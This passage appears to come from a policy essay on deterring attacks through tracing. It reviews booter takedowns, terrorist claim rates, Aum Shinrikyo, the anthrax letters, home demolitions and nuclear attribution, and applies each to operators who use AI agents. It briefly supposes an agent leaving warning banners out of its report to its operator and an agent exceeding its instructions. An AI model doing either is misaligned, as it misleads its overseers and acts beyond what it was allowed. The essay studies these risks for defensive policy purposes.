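The largest fall in the table followed a sentence, but Collier and colleagues doubt that sentences reduce attacks. Other events were disrupting the market in the autumn of 2018, and their follow-up study, *Influence, infrastructure, and recentering cybercrime policing* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2021), suggests that large booters had temporarily closed for unrelated reasons. The fall after the vDOS sentence is also hard to attribute to sentencing, because a British court passed the sentence but attacks fell more in Russia (37%) and France (30%) than in Britain (20%). Only two of the four separate sentencing events in the period were followed by a significant fall, and longer sentences did not produce larger falls.

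The follow-up study helps to explain why. The researchers interviewed nine booter providers and searched about 1.8 million messages from the chat channels where providers and customers talk. They found no discussion of sentences. The providers said they rarely noticed such cases and assumed that the people in court had made mistakes they would avoid. Providers outside the United States and Europe felt fairly safe, and customers thought they were too unimportant to pursue. One wrote, "The FBI has no control over France".

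Arrests did little better. The 2021 study counted 45 arrests in five campaigns, but three of those campaigns, with 38 of the arrests, produced no significant change in attacks. This evidence is weaker than it seems because 34 of the 38 arrests were apparently part of one international operation against booter users in December 2016. HackForums had closed its marketplace a few weeks earlier, so attacks were already low and the regression could hardly have isolated any further effect. Attacks fell after the other two campaigns, but both times the police also shut down booters.

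### Losing the service

The two longest falls in the table followed the loss of something customers needed. People found and compared booters in a section of HackForums, which its owner closed after an FBI agent phoned to warn him of the legal consequences of keeping it open. Customers had received no threat, but they no longer had an easy place to shop. The threat worked on the owner, who was a known person within reach of American law and had a legal business to protect.

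The FBI operation of 2018 closed two of the three largest booters. It also disrupted many smaller ones, which had been reselling attacks from bigger services. Several of the people who managed the servers quit, and one told the researchers that the tedious work was no longer worth the risk. This looks like ordinary deterrence of people who had a business to lose and had just seen the police close similar ones.

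In December 2022, police tried again on a larger scale, seizing 49 web addresses belonging to 48 booters. They seized 13 more in May 2023. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) studied both rounds of seizures in *Assessing the Aftermath*, using four sets of attack records. They also ran the page shown to people who tried to visit a seized site.

The first wave reduced attacks by 20 to 40% for about six weeks at most. In one set of honeypots, weekly attacks fell from about 45,000 to 25,000 and then rose above their earlier level. Some of the drop may not have been due to the police, because attacks often fall around Christmas. In December 2021, when there was no shutdown, they fell significantly in two of the four datasets. The second wave had no clear effect. Of the 48 booters in the first wave, 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours. All 11 in the second wave came back, typically within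 two days.

Police have continued to act against DDoS-for-hire services. *Europol-backed crackdown on DDoS-for-hire users targets 75,000 in global bust* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that officers from 21 countries took down another 53 web addresses in April 2026. *FBI takes down one of the longest-running DDoS-for-hire services* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the FBI seized the addresses of NightmareStresser that September. The DDoS-for-hire market was evidently still operating almost ten years after HackForums closed its marketplace.

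### Messages to beginners

From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) bought Google advertisements telling young people in Britain who searched for booters that denial-of-service attacks were illegal. Collier and colleagues compared attacks on Britain with attacks on the United States, where the advertisements did not appear, setting both series to 100 in June 2016. During 2017, the British series rose by 3.2 points per time step and the American one by 5.3. While the advertisements were running, the American series rose by 6.8 points per time step, but the British one stopped growing (−0.1). Growth in Britain resumed a few months after the campaign ended.

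The campaign cost only a few thousand pounds. Collier and colleagues doubt it frightened experienced customers, who had no need to search for a booter. They think it discouraged newcomers who had believed that booters were legal and harmless. A former provider, who quit after American police emailed him, said a personal message would feel like a second chance, especially to a younger person.

Later trials of advertisements were less encouraging. Moneva and Leukfeldt evaluated seven campaigns in the Netherlands, Denmark, Finland, Norway, Portugal and Sweden in 2021 and 2022. They used difference-in-differences, comparing the change in attacks on each country with the change in similar countries that had no campaign. For example, if attacks fell by 10% in both Denmark and the comparison countries, the campaign's estimated effect would be zero.

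Five campaigns had no significant effect. Attacks fell by 36% during the Portuguese campaign and rose by 30% during one of the two Dutch campaigns. These results don't prove that advertisements are useless. Attacks fell by an estimated 27% in Denmark, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance. Google also cut the Norwegian campaign short. And an advertisement in one country can't influence customers elsewhere; in one booter's records, only 48% of attacks on the Netherlands came from inside the country.

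The British result now looks less secure, since it rests on one campaign in one country. Moneva and Leukfeldt note that the NCA was also visiting people at home and running workshops at the time, so the advertisements may not account for the whole effect. If the visits mattered, that is encouraging for tracing, because a home visit shows people that the police know who they are, while an advertisement shows only that the police are interested in the subject.

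The April 2026 operation offers a much larger test of that idea. Police sent more than 75,000 warning emails and letters to people they had identified as booter users. Seized databases held more than three million accounts, so police sent fewer than one warning for every 40 accounts, although some people probably had several accounts. Nobody seems to have published an evaluation yet.

### Where the customers went

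The recovery after 2022 is the clearest measurement of displacement among computer attackers. The booters that returned had almost the same names and designs but attracted 80 to 90% fewer visits, yet attack numbers recovered. Two large booters that the police had not closed stayed roughly the same size. *Taking Down Booters*, a summary by the Cambridge researchers on Light Blue Touchpaper, attributes the recovery to "a scattering of smaller services". In 2018, by contrast, a single surviving booter ended up with about 60% of the market.

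Attack counts can't show whether the old customers moved or new ones replaced them. Many customers did know of alternatives, since about a quarter of the internet addresses that visited a seized site also tried at least one other. Collier and colleagues also think that some booters were moving to networks of hijacked machines that send traffic directly, because from March 2019 the number of reflected attacks levelled off while the booters' own attack totals kept rising.

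When PayPal shut accounts linked to booters, only 11% of vDOS customers who had paid through PayPal switched to Bitcoin. Most of the customers apparently thought it easier to find another booter than to learn to use a cryptocurrency.

Switching from a hosted AI model to an open-weight one takes more effort than finding another booter, so a smaller share of casual operators would probably switch.

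### When the intruder is an AI agent

Every message in these studies was meant for a person. Suppose an operator tells an agent to look for weak points in 500 companies overnight, and every company's server displays a warning banner. In the morning he reads a list of the passwords the agent collected, which doesn't mention the banners, so his estimate of the risk hasn't changed. Publicity can still influence him before he sends the agent, but a threat on the target's computer reaches him only if the agent reports it.

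The banner trials may already show some of this, if many of the intruders were programs. But an AI agent can understand a banner, unlike a simple password-guessing program. The agent might treat the warning as evidence that the job is unauthorised and stop, which would be a form of denial. Or its operator might have told it to move on from any machine with a banner. The trials ran from 2011 to 2013, so they can't show which is more likely.

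Vu and colleagues found that some customers had connected their own software directly to a booter, and that this software went on ordering attacks from seized services for months. One customer's software repeatedly ordered three-hour attacks on the same few victims, at around 500 sessions a day for about six weeks. The researchers suspect that this customer was a reseller who had not noticed the seizure. The software was far simpler than an AI agent, but it shows that an automated client can keep going when nobody reads the warning. That need not matter if the service has been shut down, as it had here, because the orders launched no attacks.

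An AI vendor could stop an agent in the same way by suspending its account, and could also warn the account holder directly so that the warning reaches a person.

### Small attacks and catastrophic ones

Booter customers are a poor model for someone who wants to black out a region. Most are young, buy a few attacks and soon lose interest. Many thought this was legal. Only about 2% of visits to the seized sites came through a public proxy or similar service that hides the visitor's address, and Vu and colleagues saw none through Tor, a network designed for anonymity. These customers were easy to trace, yet most expected no consequences. Telling them that the police were interested gave them new information, but a saboteur already knows that his plan is a crime.

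Attack counts also don't show changes in severity. *'Attackers are steering their botnets with greater precision and control'* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that law enforcement has had an effect, but that powerful networks of hijacked machines and cloud servers have made attacks more intense. The Cambridge researchers would consider it a success if booters became niche services for committed criminals, but a similar result with AI agents would not be very reassuring if a committed few pose most of the risk of catastrophe.

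A delay is also less useful against a single planned attack than against frequent ones. If weekly attacks fall from 45,000 to 25,000 for six weeks, there are about 120,000 fewer attacks. Someone planning a single attack on a power grid can wait six weeks and carry it out anyway. The delay would help only if the police found the attacker or the power company repaired its defences in the meantime.

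The evidence is more relevant to people who might move into serious crime. FBI agents told Collier and colleagues that booters teach young people skills they can later use for worse offences. If so, discouraging beginners might reduce the number of capable attackers several years later. The studies tracked attacks rather than individuals, so they can't show how many of those who gave up would have gone on to more serious crimes.

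## Terrorists and mass killers who expected to be identified or to die

The prospect of being traced can deter only attackers who want to stay hidden. Terrorists leave most of their attacks unclaimed. *The Strategic Logic of Credit Claiming* (Abrahms and Conrad, 2016) calls anonymous attacks perplexing, since an attack meant to publicise a grievance achieves little if nobody knows whose grievance it was.

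### How often terrorists claim their attacks

Groups claimed between 8 and 13% of attacks each year from 2018 to 2022, according to Small Wars Journal's *Claimed or Unclaimed* (2026), which uses incident records from the Global Terrorism Trends and Analysis Center. Claims rose sharply in 2023 and 2024, mostly because Hamas, Hezbollah, the Houthis and allied militias openly claimed attacks in the regional fighting that followed 7 October 2023. The political scientist Eric Min found a similar rate in an older count, with about 4,000 openly claimed attacks among 30,000 in the Global Terrorism Database, according to The National Interest's *Why Terrorists Do—and Don't—Take Credit for Attacks*. In the 1970s, by contrast, groups claimed about 60% of attacks.

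The rate depends heavily on who the attackers are. The table gives GTTAC's figures for 2021 to 2024.

| Attackers | Share of attacks claimed |
|---|---|
| Anarchists | 77.1% |
| Iran-backed groups | 37.4% |
| Jihadist groups | 29.5% |
| Ethnic nationalists | 20.2% |
| Left-wing groups | 19.0% |
| Right-wing extremists | 11.1% |

Individual organisations differ even more. The Baloch Liberation Front, a separatist group, claimed 95% of its attacks, while the Islamic State's branch in Mozambique claimed 21%.

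Terrorist groups often leave attacks unclaimed to avoid retaliation, which is encouraging for deterrence because these groups already weigh the consequences of being identified. Groups that work for a foreign government may stay silent so that their sponsor can deny involvement. Other groups stay silent because they only want to frighten people, and their victims may know who attacked them. In one set of records covering 1998 to 2016, investigators or journalists attributed about half of the unclaimed attacks to a particular group. We therefore can't infer from claim rates how many attackers fear being identified.

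It is also unclear whether a group would claim a catastrophe. Small Wars Journal reports that groups are more likely to claim suicide attacks and attacks with many casualties, but less likely to claim attacks on civilians. These factors point in opposite directions for an attack that killed thousands of civilians. Covert methods, which include sabotage, had the lowest claim rate of any type of attack at 15.4%, compared with 23.2% for coordinated attacks on several targets. An AI agent's attack on a power grid would most resemble sabotage, although almost all the sabotage in these records did far less damage.

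Groups also claim attacks they did not carry out, to seem more powerful than they are. After an anonymous attack by an AI agent, several groups might claim responsibility, and investigators would have to rule out the false claims before anyone could retaliate.

People who carry out public massacres alone usually do not try to stay anonymous, and many do not survive. The FBI counted 160 "active shooter" incidents in the United States from 2000 to 2013. The attacker died by suicide in 64 of them (40%), and police killed other attackers. The count includes any attempt to kill people in a populated place, so many of these incidents killed few people. Better tracing would have added almost nothing to the risk these attackers faced, because they shot people in front of witnesses.

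However, that record is weak evidence about who would misuse an AI agent, because it leaves out people who would kill strangers only if they could do it from a safe distance.

### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo hid its attacks for two years. In 1993 it released anthrax over a neighbourhood, where residents complained of the smell but nobody fell ill. In 1994, in the city of Matsumoto, it used the nerve agent sarin to attack the homes of three judges who were about to rule on a case against it. The judges survived, but eight other people died and hundreds were injured. As The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo's legacy of toxic terror* describes, the police did not connect the attack to the sect. For months they suspected a local man whose wife was among the victims.

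On 20 March 1995, members of the sect released sarin on five trains in the Tokyo subway, killing at least 12 people. The attackers planned to survive, and each left the train and met a driver waiting at street level, according to *Aum Shinrikyo: Once and Future Threat?* The sect's leaders had learned that the police were about to carry out a large raid on their compounds, and the court that sentenced the sect's founder, Shoko Asahara, to death found that he ordered the attack to disrupt the raid. Tokyo's police had received protective gear against chemical weapons a week before the attack, and they raided the sect's buildings within 48 hours of it.

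Aum thus attacked because it expected the police to identify it. In Becker's terms, the sect already faced severe punishment for its earlier crimes, so another attack added little to the expected penalty and offered some chance of avoiding it. Any tracing system that alerts suspects before the police can arrest them risks provoking such an attack. A warning letter may be the right response to a teenager who has paid for a denial-of-service attack, but if a vendor sent one to a group that was almost ready to release a nerve agent, the group might attack sooner.

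Earlier tracing would probably have prevented the Tokyo attack, though by interdiction rather than deterrence. If the police had linked the Matsumoto attack to the sect, they would have had nearly nine months to arrest its members.

Aum's biological weapons programme also raises doubts about deterrence by denial. Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, concludes that repeated failures did not dissuade the sect, which kept trying and put more effort into chemical weapons. Much of what is known about its thinking comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2011), which draws on interviews with imprisoned members, including some awaiting execution. These members can explain what the sect did, but they have reasons to exaggerate how little choice they had.

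### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The notes inside praised Allah and carried the date of the September 11 attacks, which suggested that Islamist terrorists had sent them. The FBI eventually concluded that the sender was an American scientist.

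The spores belonged to a strain that many laboratories used, so the strain alone could not identify the source. Scientists found unusual mutations in a small minority of the spores, developed tests for them, and compared the spores in the letters with more than 1,000 laboratory samples. The combination of mutations pointed to one flask at the US Army's infectious disease institute in Maryland. Many people had access to that flask, so investigators used ordinary evidence, such as records of who had worked alone at night, to narrow the list to Bruce Ivins, the researcher who looked after the flask.

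Ivins killed himself in July 2008, almost seven years after the letters, while prosecutors were preparing to charge him. By then the government had spent years investigating a different scientist, Steven Hatfill, and had agreed to pay him a settlement worth $5.8 million. The Justice Department closed the case in 2010. In 2011, a committee of the US National Academies reviewed the science and concluded that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. The genetic evidence was consistent with the flask being the source, but the same mutations might have arisen independently in another laboratory's stock.

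The flask was like a vendor account with many users. The genetic tests served as the session and account links, but investigators needed ordinary detective work for the identity link. The punishment link failed because the suspect died, and no court ever tested the case against him.

If Ivins was guilty, he might have been deterrable, since he had a career and a family and apparently expected to stay hidden. But the tests that led investigators to his flask did not exist when the anthrax letters were posted, so only a sender who expected forensic methods to improve would have worried about them. An operator using an AI agent today might similarly worry that a vendor will one day search its old logs with better tools, but only if the vendor keeps those logs.

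Aum's programme and the 2001 letters are a tiny sample, but Bleek counts them as the only known attempts by anyone other than a state to make and spread this kind of biological weapon.

### The people around an attacker

After September 11, 2001, many analysts thought that terrorists could not be deterred. President Bush's 2002 security strategy stated that "Traditional concepts of deterrence will not work against a terrorist enemy." Trager and Zagorcheva (2006), in *Deterring Terrorism*, describe three arguments for this view. Terrorists may be irrational. They may be committed enough to their cause to die for it, as the political scientist Robert Pape argued. And they may have no "return address", as Richard Betts put it, where a government could retaliate.

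Davis and Jenkins (2002), in *Deterrence and Influence in Counterterrorism*, partly agreed with the sceptics. They called deterrence "too limiting and too naive" for the war on terrorism and preferred to speak of influence, which ranges from bribes to military force. They thought a leader such as Osama bin Laden was very unlikely to respond to threats. But they argued that al-Qaeda should be treated as a system rather than a single decision-maker. The system included leaders, lieutenants, financiers, suppliers, recruiters, foot soldiers and sympathetic preachers, many of whom had more to lose than bin Laden. Their best example is a wealthy financier who secretly supports al-Qaeda while living comfortably with his family.

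Davis and Jenkins also divide a would-be martyr's decision into four beliefs. He has to be sure that the attack is righteous, and believe that the future is hopeless if he does nothing, that heaven will reward him, and that his loved ones will benefit or at least not suffer too much. A government, a cleric or a relative might change any of these beliefs. They add that dying in a failed mission has far less appeal, even to people who are willing to die. So stronger defences might deter a suicidal attacker whom prison would not. Failure doesn't deter everyone, since Aum persisted after its failures, but its members risked much less each time than a suicide bomber does.

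Two of their proposals for preventing mass-casualty attacks are relevant to tracing. One was for the United States to announce that it would attack any state that even tolerated terrorists acquiring weapons for such attacks on its territory, and that it would lower its standard of evidence for deciding who was guilty. The model of Baliga and colleagues is a reason for caution, since in one of its examples the best commitment was to retaliate only after strong evidence. The other proposal was to persuade people in the Middle East that a contagious disease released in America would spread to their own countries and kill huge numbers there. That threat does not require tracing the attacker, because the disease would harm his own people whether or not he was caught, but it would not deter someone who wants everybody to die.

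### Early stages of a plot

Trager and Zagorcheva agree that the least motivated people in a network are the easiest to deter, and add that they are easier to deter early in a plot. They treat a plot as a series of decisions. At each stage, a person weighs the risk of detection and punishment against the value of the attack multiplied by its chance of success. That chance is low early on, so a fairly modest threat can be enough to deter someone.

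Suppose a financier values a successful attack at $1 million and considers a prison sentence as bad as losing $400,000. When the plotters first ask him for money, the attack has a 5% chance of success, so it is worth $50,000 to him. If he thinks he has a 20% chance of being caught, his expected penalty is $80,000, and he refuses. If they instead ask him just before the attack, when it has an 80% chance of success, it is worth $800,000 to him, and even certain imprisonment would not deter him. Tracing the first steps of a plot might therefore deter people whom tracing the final attack would not.

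The September 11 attacks took about five years to prepare. Mohammed Atta and his associates had to recruit people, raise money, obtain visas, rent housing and take flying lessons, and at each step somebody might have noticed them or one of them might have backed out. Police find the early stages of such plots hard to detect because many of these steps are legal and look innocent. If plotters use an AI model to plan, its vendor may see more of this preparation than the police do.

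### Threatening a political cause

Trager and Zagorcheva propose deterring people who do not care about prison or death by threatening their political goals. When they wrote, most groups on the American list of foreign terrorist organisations were mainly fighting local conflicts, such as campaigns for a region's independence. The United States had little stake in many of these conflicts, so it could offer to stay out of one as long as the group refused to help al-Qaeda, and threaten to support the group's local enemy if it helped. The group would then have something to lose even if all its members were willing to die.

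This kind of threat has to come with a credible offer to spare the group if it holds back. If a government intends to destroy a group no matter how the group behaves, the group gains nothing by restraint. Trager and Zagorcheva therefore argue that using force against every terrorist group would push the groups to cooperate with one another.

The approach also reduces the return address problem. A government that can't find a group's members can still give money and weapons to the group's opponents or block its fundraising. The government has to know which group was responsible, but not who planted the bomb. A true claim of responsibility could be enough.

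Trager and Zagorcheva's example of partial success is Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement. Israel bombarded Lebanon in 1996 without stopping Hezbollah's rockets, but in an agreement that year Hezbollah promised not to attack targets inside Israel, and Israel promised not to attack Lebanese civilians. Trager and Zagorcheva judged that the agreement had generally limited the fighting up to the time they wrote. A few months after their article appeared, Hezbollah captured two Israeli soldiers in a cross-border raid, and a war followed. Ten years of restraint is a considerable achievement, but a single failure would matter more if the aim were to prevent the killing of thousands of people.

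They accept that nobody can deter a highly motivated group whose aims are exactly opposed to the state's, and they put parts of al-Qaeda in this category. They also accept that such a group may appear deterred while it prepares a larger attack, and that concessions to one group may encourage others to demand the same. They add that some groups want retaliation because it angers moderates and brings in recruits, so threatening retaliation would only encourage them.

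NSI (2024), reviewing later work, lists other things that groups value and governments might threaten, including popularity, religious legitimacy, prestige and safe haven. All of these belong to organisations with followers. Ivins, if he was guilty, had no movement whose hopes the government could threaten, and a lone operator with an AI agent probably would not have one either.

### Demolishing the homes of suicide attackers

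Israel has tried to deter suicide attackers by destroying their families' homes. Benmelech, Berrebi and Klor (2015), in *Counter-Suicide-Terrorism*, compared two kinds of demolition during the second Palestinian uprising. In punitive demolitions, the army destroyed the homes of people it linked to attacks. In precautionary demolitions, it destroyed houses because of their location, such as near a border or a road that settlers used, regardless of what the occupants had done.

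The researchers matched the demolitions with the home districts of all 150 Palestinian suicide attackers between October 2000 and December 2005. They then asked whether fewer attackers came from a district in the month after more houses there were demolished. In simplified form, their model is

expected attackers = exp(−0.0607 × punitive demolitions last month + district effect + year effect)

The district effect accounts for lasting differences between places, and the year effect for changes that affected every district. Without these adjustments, demolitions seem to go with more attacks, because the army demolished more houses in the districts that produced more attackers. After adjustment, each punitive demolition multiplied the expected number of attackers by exp(−0.0607), or about 0.94.

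| | Punitive demolitions | Precautionary demolitions |
|---|---|---|
| Period covered | 2000 to 2005 | 2004 and 2005 |
| Houses destroyed | 628 | 1,172 |
| Residents | about 4,070 | about 10,780 |
| Size of a typical increase (one standard deviation) | 2 houses in a month | 8 houses in a month |
| Change in attackers the next month | 11.7% fewer | 48.7% more |
| Suicide attackers in the period | 150 | 28 |

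Benmelech and colleagues conclude that punishment deters when it targets the people responsible and backfires when it hits people at random. Curfews, which punish everyone, were also associated with more suicide attacks. If the researchers are right, punishing people misidentified as attackers might not only fail to deter attacks but also create new attackers.

The deterrent effect was small, clearest in the first month and almost gone within six months. Demolitions in neighbouring districts had no significant effect, though one would expect a general threat to influence people there too. At the average district's rate of about 0.15 attackers a month, it would take roughly 115 demolitions to prevent one attacker. The true number was probably lower, since the army carried out most demolitions in more violent districts. But each house had six or seven residents on average, so hundreds of people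 might have lost their homes for each attacker prevented.

Human rights organisations argued before Israel's Supreme Court that the demolitions were a war crime because they punished innocent people for others' acts. Israeli officials replied that the Fourth Geneva Convention allows an army to destroy property when military operations make it absolutely necessary, and the court declined to interfere. Evidence of deterrence does not answer the objection, because collective punishment is unjust even if it deters attacks. Udi Shani, the general who led a military review of the policy, told The New Republic that most of the security professionals on his committee favoured continuing the demolitions because they had seen families turn in would-be attackers. The committee still opposed the policy, partly on moral grounds and partly because of how it looked abroad.

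The statistics are also open to doubt because the army often arrested people at about the same time as it demolished houses, and the researchers had no figures for arrests by district. If an arrest broke up a cell, attacks would have fallen even if the demolitions deterred nobody. To test this, the researchers left out the 20 cases in which a demolition closely followed an attack, when other military action was most intense, and the result barely changed. This makes arrests a less likely explanation, but it does not rule out the effect of arrests made at other times. In some versions of the analysis, particularly those that control for curfews, the effect of demolitions is only marginally significant or loses significance.

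The 48.7% rise after precautionary demolitions is less certain than the fall after punitive ones. It is statistically significant only when the researchers both leave out Rafah, the town where more than half of the precautionary demolitions took place, and group the data by district instead of by town or village. It is also based on no more than 28 attackers. Because the study covers only suicide attacks, it can't show whether people who gave up on them turned to shootings or rockets instead.

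### Attackers who die and helpers who mean to live

The study may be weaker evidence about suicidal attackers than it seems. The army demolished 628 houses, but there were only 150 suicide attackers. Even if every attacker's family had lost a house, about three quarters of the houses would have belonged to other people, including those accused of planning attacks, sending the attackers or sheltering them. Many of these people expected to survive. Attacks may therefore have fallen partly because handlers feared losing their own homes, rather than because bombers worried about their families.

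The attackers' handlers could often be located too. For 114 of the 150 attackers, the researchers knew where the commander who sent them was based. In 103 of these cases, the commander came from the same district as the attacker.

A court will probably never punish a suicide bomber, but identifying him can lead a good investigation to his phone, his money and the person who sent him. That handler may face the same evidence and the full penalty. The strongest argument for tracing suicidal attackers is that it threatens the people they depend on.

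Deterrence may prevent bombings even when critics are right that it cannot deter the bomber. An organisation with plenty of volunteers can replace a bomber who changes his mind, but it may have far fewer people who can build a bomb or move money unnoticed. Deterring one of them could prevent several attacks.

### When an AI agent replaces the helpers

This argument depends on attackers needing other people. An AI agent could do much of the work that Davis and Jenkins assign to a network's members, such as finding targets, planning journeys, handling payments and writing to possible recruits. Each person it replaces might have been too frightened to take part or might have told the police.

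Suppose a plot needs five helpers, and each has a 10% chance of stopping it, either by refusing to help or by informing the police. If their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one stops the plot is about 41% (1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup>). If AI agents replace four of the helpers, it falls to 10%. If they replace all five, only the attacker is left to deter, and unlike the helpers, he may not care about punishment.

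The number of human helpers an agent could replace depends on the attack. It might replace all of them in a cyberattack on a power grid, since the whole operation can take place on computers. An attack with a biological or chemical weapon still needs materials and equipment, which somebody has to sell or steal. Suppliers usually have a business and a reputation to protect, and most would not knowingly take part. Requiring them to check their customers could therefore still stop an attacker who has no human accomplices, by denying them supplies rather than by deterring them.

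If the agent runs on a hosted model, the vendor becomes a new kind of helper, one that has no sympathy with the cause and usually does not know what it is helping with. Vendors have a lot to lose, like the owner of HackForums, who closed his booter marketplace after a call from the FBI. Governments could threaten to fine vendors that ignore signs of an attack, and that threat would work even if the operator planned to die. A vendor's logs may also be better evidence than a conspirator's memory. If the attacker runs an open-weight model on their own computer, there is no vendor to threaten.

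An organisation's leader could instead replace the bomber with an agent, sending it to sabotage a chemical plant or a railway's signals without having to recruit somebody willing to die. Tracing would work better in this case because the trail from an agent leads towards the person who gave it its orders, who wanted to survive, whereas investigators of a suicide bombing start with a dead bomber and have to find out who sent him.

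An attacker who uses an AI agent instead of accomplices still has family and friends who could report him. Some Palestinian families contacted the Israeli army to stop a relative's attack. Israeli officials attributed this to the threat that the families' houses would be demolished, but parents also want their son to live. These families could act because they had noticed a change in their relative or learned whom he was meeting. If an attacker plans alone with an AI agent, he meets fewer people and his family has less to notice.

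## States that were publicly blamed for attacks

A government that fears retaliation can get somebody else to attack for it. The United States justified invading Iraq in 2003 partly by the fear that a hostile state would secretly give terrorists a nuclear weapon, and the same fear later became an argument for bombing Iran's nuclear sites. Secretly arming terrorists works only if the victim never connects them to the state that armed them. A government that sent an AI agent to commit sabotage would similarly depend on the victim not tracing the agent back to it.

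### Arming terrorists and hoping to stay hidden

*Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists* (Lieber and Press, 2013) argues that no leader who fears retaliation would give them one. A leader who didn't care about retaliation could launch the weapon himself, and one who did would give it to terrorists only if he expected to remain anonymous. The argument therefore depends on how often victims find out who attacked them.

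Terrorists have never set off a nuclear weapon, so Lieber and Press studied conventional attacks. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Who's afraid of nuclear terrorism?* (2013), they used a database of more than 18,000 attacks from 1998 to 2008.

| Attacks | Share traced to a perpetrator |
|---|---|
| Up to 4 deaths, anywhere | 40% |
| More than 100 deaths, anywhere | 73% |
| 10 or more deaths, in the United States or a major ally | 97% |

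The pattern fits Lindsay's argument that investigators try harder when the stakes are higher. In *The Sham of All Fears* (2013), a summary of the article, Lieber and Press give the numbers behind the last row as 36 attacks out of 37. With so few cases, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as one in seven. Some of the attributions presumably rest on a group's own claim, and a group acting for a secret sponsor would have good reason not to claim its attack. Press points out, however, that the United States had firmly linked the September 11 attacks to al-Qaeda well before al-Qaeda claimed them.

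Lieber and Press think investigators could then easily identify the group's sponsor. A leader would trust a nuclear weapon only to a group with a long record of competence and loyalty, and other countries' intelligence services tend to know about such relationships. Pakistan, for example, would not stake its survival on Hezbollah, which Iran sponsors. Most sponsored groups have only one or two sponsors. In 2013, Pakistan was the only state sponsor of terrorism that had nuclear weapons or enough material to make one.

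### Theft, weak evidence and untested threats

Most critics accept that states are very unlikely to deliberately hand nuclear weapons to terrorists, but doubt that this removes much of the danger. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New Study Downplays Threat of "Nuclear Handoff," But Nuclear Terrorism Threat Remains* (2013) argues that terrorists are more likely to steal material and build a bomb themselves. The world had about 1.39 million kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and the amount needed for a crude bomb would be too small a share of that to notice. Threatening to punish states that hand over weapons does nothing to prevent theft, unless the threat also covers states that guard their material badly.

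Litwak (2016), in *Deterring Nuclear Terrorism*, discusses whether a state should be punished if its carelessness lets terrorists steal nuclear material. Since North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006, the United States has said that it would hold any state that helped terrorists get nuclear weapons "fully accountable". The phrase is deliberately vague and does not commit the United States to retaliate. Fear of punishment might lead a careless government to secure its uranium properly. But the more a government fears being blamed for a theft, the less willing it may be to let foreigners inspect its storage sites. Litwak thinks policymakers can manage this tension but not remove it.

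A guilty government could also claim that thieves or a rogue faction took the bomb. One reader of the summary by Lieber and Press raised this possibility, noting that part of the Pakistani state had probably sheltered Osama bin Laden and that American retribution had been limited. Press replied that an adviser who proposed such an excuse to Iran's supreme leader would be hanged. This is a good answer to a planned deception, since no leader would stake his country on his enemies' sympathy. It is less helpful if a faction really did act alone, because the victim would then have to decide whether to punish a whole country for it. Leah (2013), in the mostly favourable *Article Review 25*, adds that the source could be an individual, such as A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani scientist whose network passed nuclear technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea.

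Nuclear forensics, which compares the isotopes in bomb material with samples from known reactors, enrichment plants and mines, might help show who was telling the truth. It works only if investigators already have samples from the right place, and the American collection has gaps. *Uncertain Justice for Nuclear Terror* concludes that the prospects for deterrence through nuclear attribution are uncertain, and recommends that the United States keep its threats ambiguous. Lieber and Press think the debate pays too much attention to isotopes. Their Belfer Center policy brief, *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, credits the 97% rate to phone intercepts, informants, routine police work and tips from allies. It adds that officials who complain in public about poor forensics encourage enemies to think an anonymous attack is possible.

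Intelligence can also be wrong. In 2009, the CIA intercepted a conversation suggesting that the Taliban had acquired "nuclear devices". The claim alarmed the American government but turned out to be unfounded.

The threat to retaliate against a state that gives terrorists a nuclear weapon has never been tested. The Wilson Quarterly credits the fear of retaliation with preventing nuclear terrorism for more than six decades, but governments also have a strong reason not to give their most powerful weapon to a group they can't control. The group might reveal where it got the bomb or attack a different target. Governments might therefore have withheld the weapon even without the threat of retaliation.

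### Few sources of uranium, many sources of AI

Lieber and Press's argument depends heavily on the short list of suspects. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and in 2016 about two dozen had weapons-grade material in civilian stocks. If investigators could identify the material in a bomb, they could rule out nearly every government as a suspect.

Identifying the AI model behind an attack would eliminate far fewer suspects. Anyone, including the victim's own citizens, could have downloaded an open-weight model, and a hosted model might have millions of customers.

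A state also wouldn't need a trusted ally to carry out an attack with an AI agent, because it could run the agent on its own computers. Lieber and Press expect investigators to identify a sponsor of nuclear terrorism through its long relationship with a terrorist group, but in this case there would be no such relationship to find.

The theft excuse is also more believable for AI, because criminals misuse AI models all the time, while missing uranium causes a scandal. An accused government could say that criminals on its territory had run the agent, which would often be true. It might also say that the agent had exceeded its instructions, and the Hugging Face intrusion makes that excuse harder to dismiss than Press's imagined plot.

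The link between an attack's damage and the effort to find the culprit carries over better, since a deadly blackout would also prompt an enormous investigation. For less harmful attacks, the 40% rate in the table's first row is a better guide than the 97% in the last.

### What happens to named hackers

Governments have blamed one another for computer attacks many times. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* lists 30 campaigns between 2012 and 2024 that the American government attributed to people working for foreign states. Officials often fail to find the culprit, but they have succeeded often enough to show what happens when they do.

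*Persistent Enforcement* (Hinck and Maurer, 2020), the most detailed study of the consequences, collected the US criminal charges made public since 2014 against state-linked foreign hackers and online propagandists. It found 24 cases against 93 people. Seven cases concerned China, seven Iran, six Russia, three Syria and one North Korea.

Criminal charges require better evidence than a public accusation does. Prosecutors have to persuade a grand jury or a judge that there is probable cause, and be ready to prove the case at trial. They also have to name particular people, while foreign ministries mostly care about which state was responsible. Gathering this evidence takes time. Russian officers hacked the Democratic National Committee in 2016, but prosecutors did not announce charges against them until July 2018.

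Only 6% of the accused, five or six people, had been arrested. Most of the arrests that Hinck and Maurer describe took place in countries willing to cooperate with the United States. Canada arrested Su Bin, who had helped Chinese military hackers steal aircraft designs, and Karim Baratov, a criminal whom Russian intelligence officers had hired to break into Yahoo accounts. Turkey arrested an Iranian, Nima Golestaneh, but President Obama later granted him clemency as part of negotiations over Iran's nuclear programme. An officer who stays at home is almost as safe after being identified as before.

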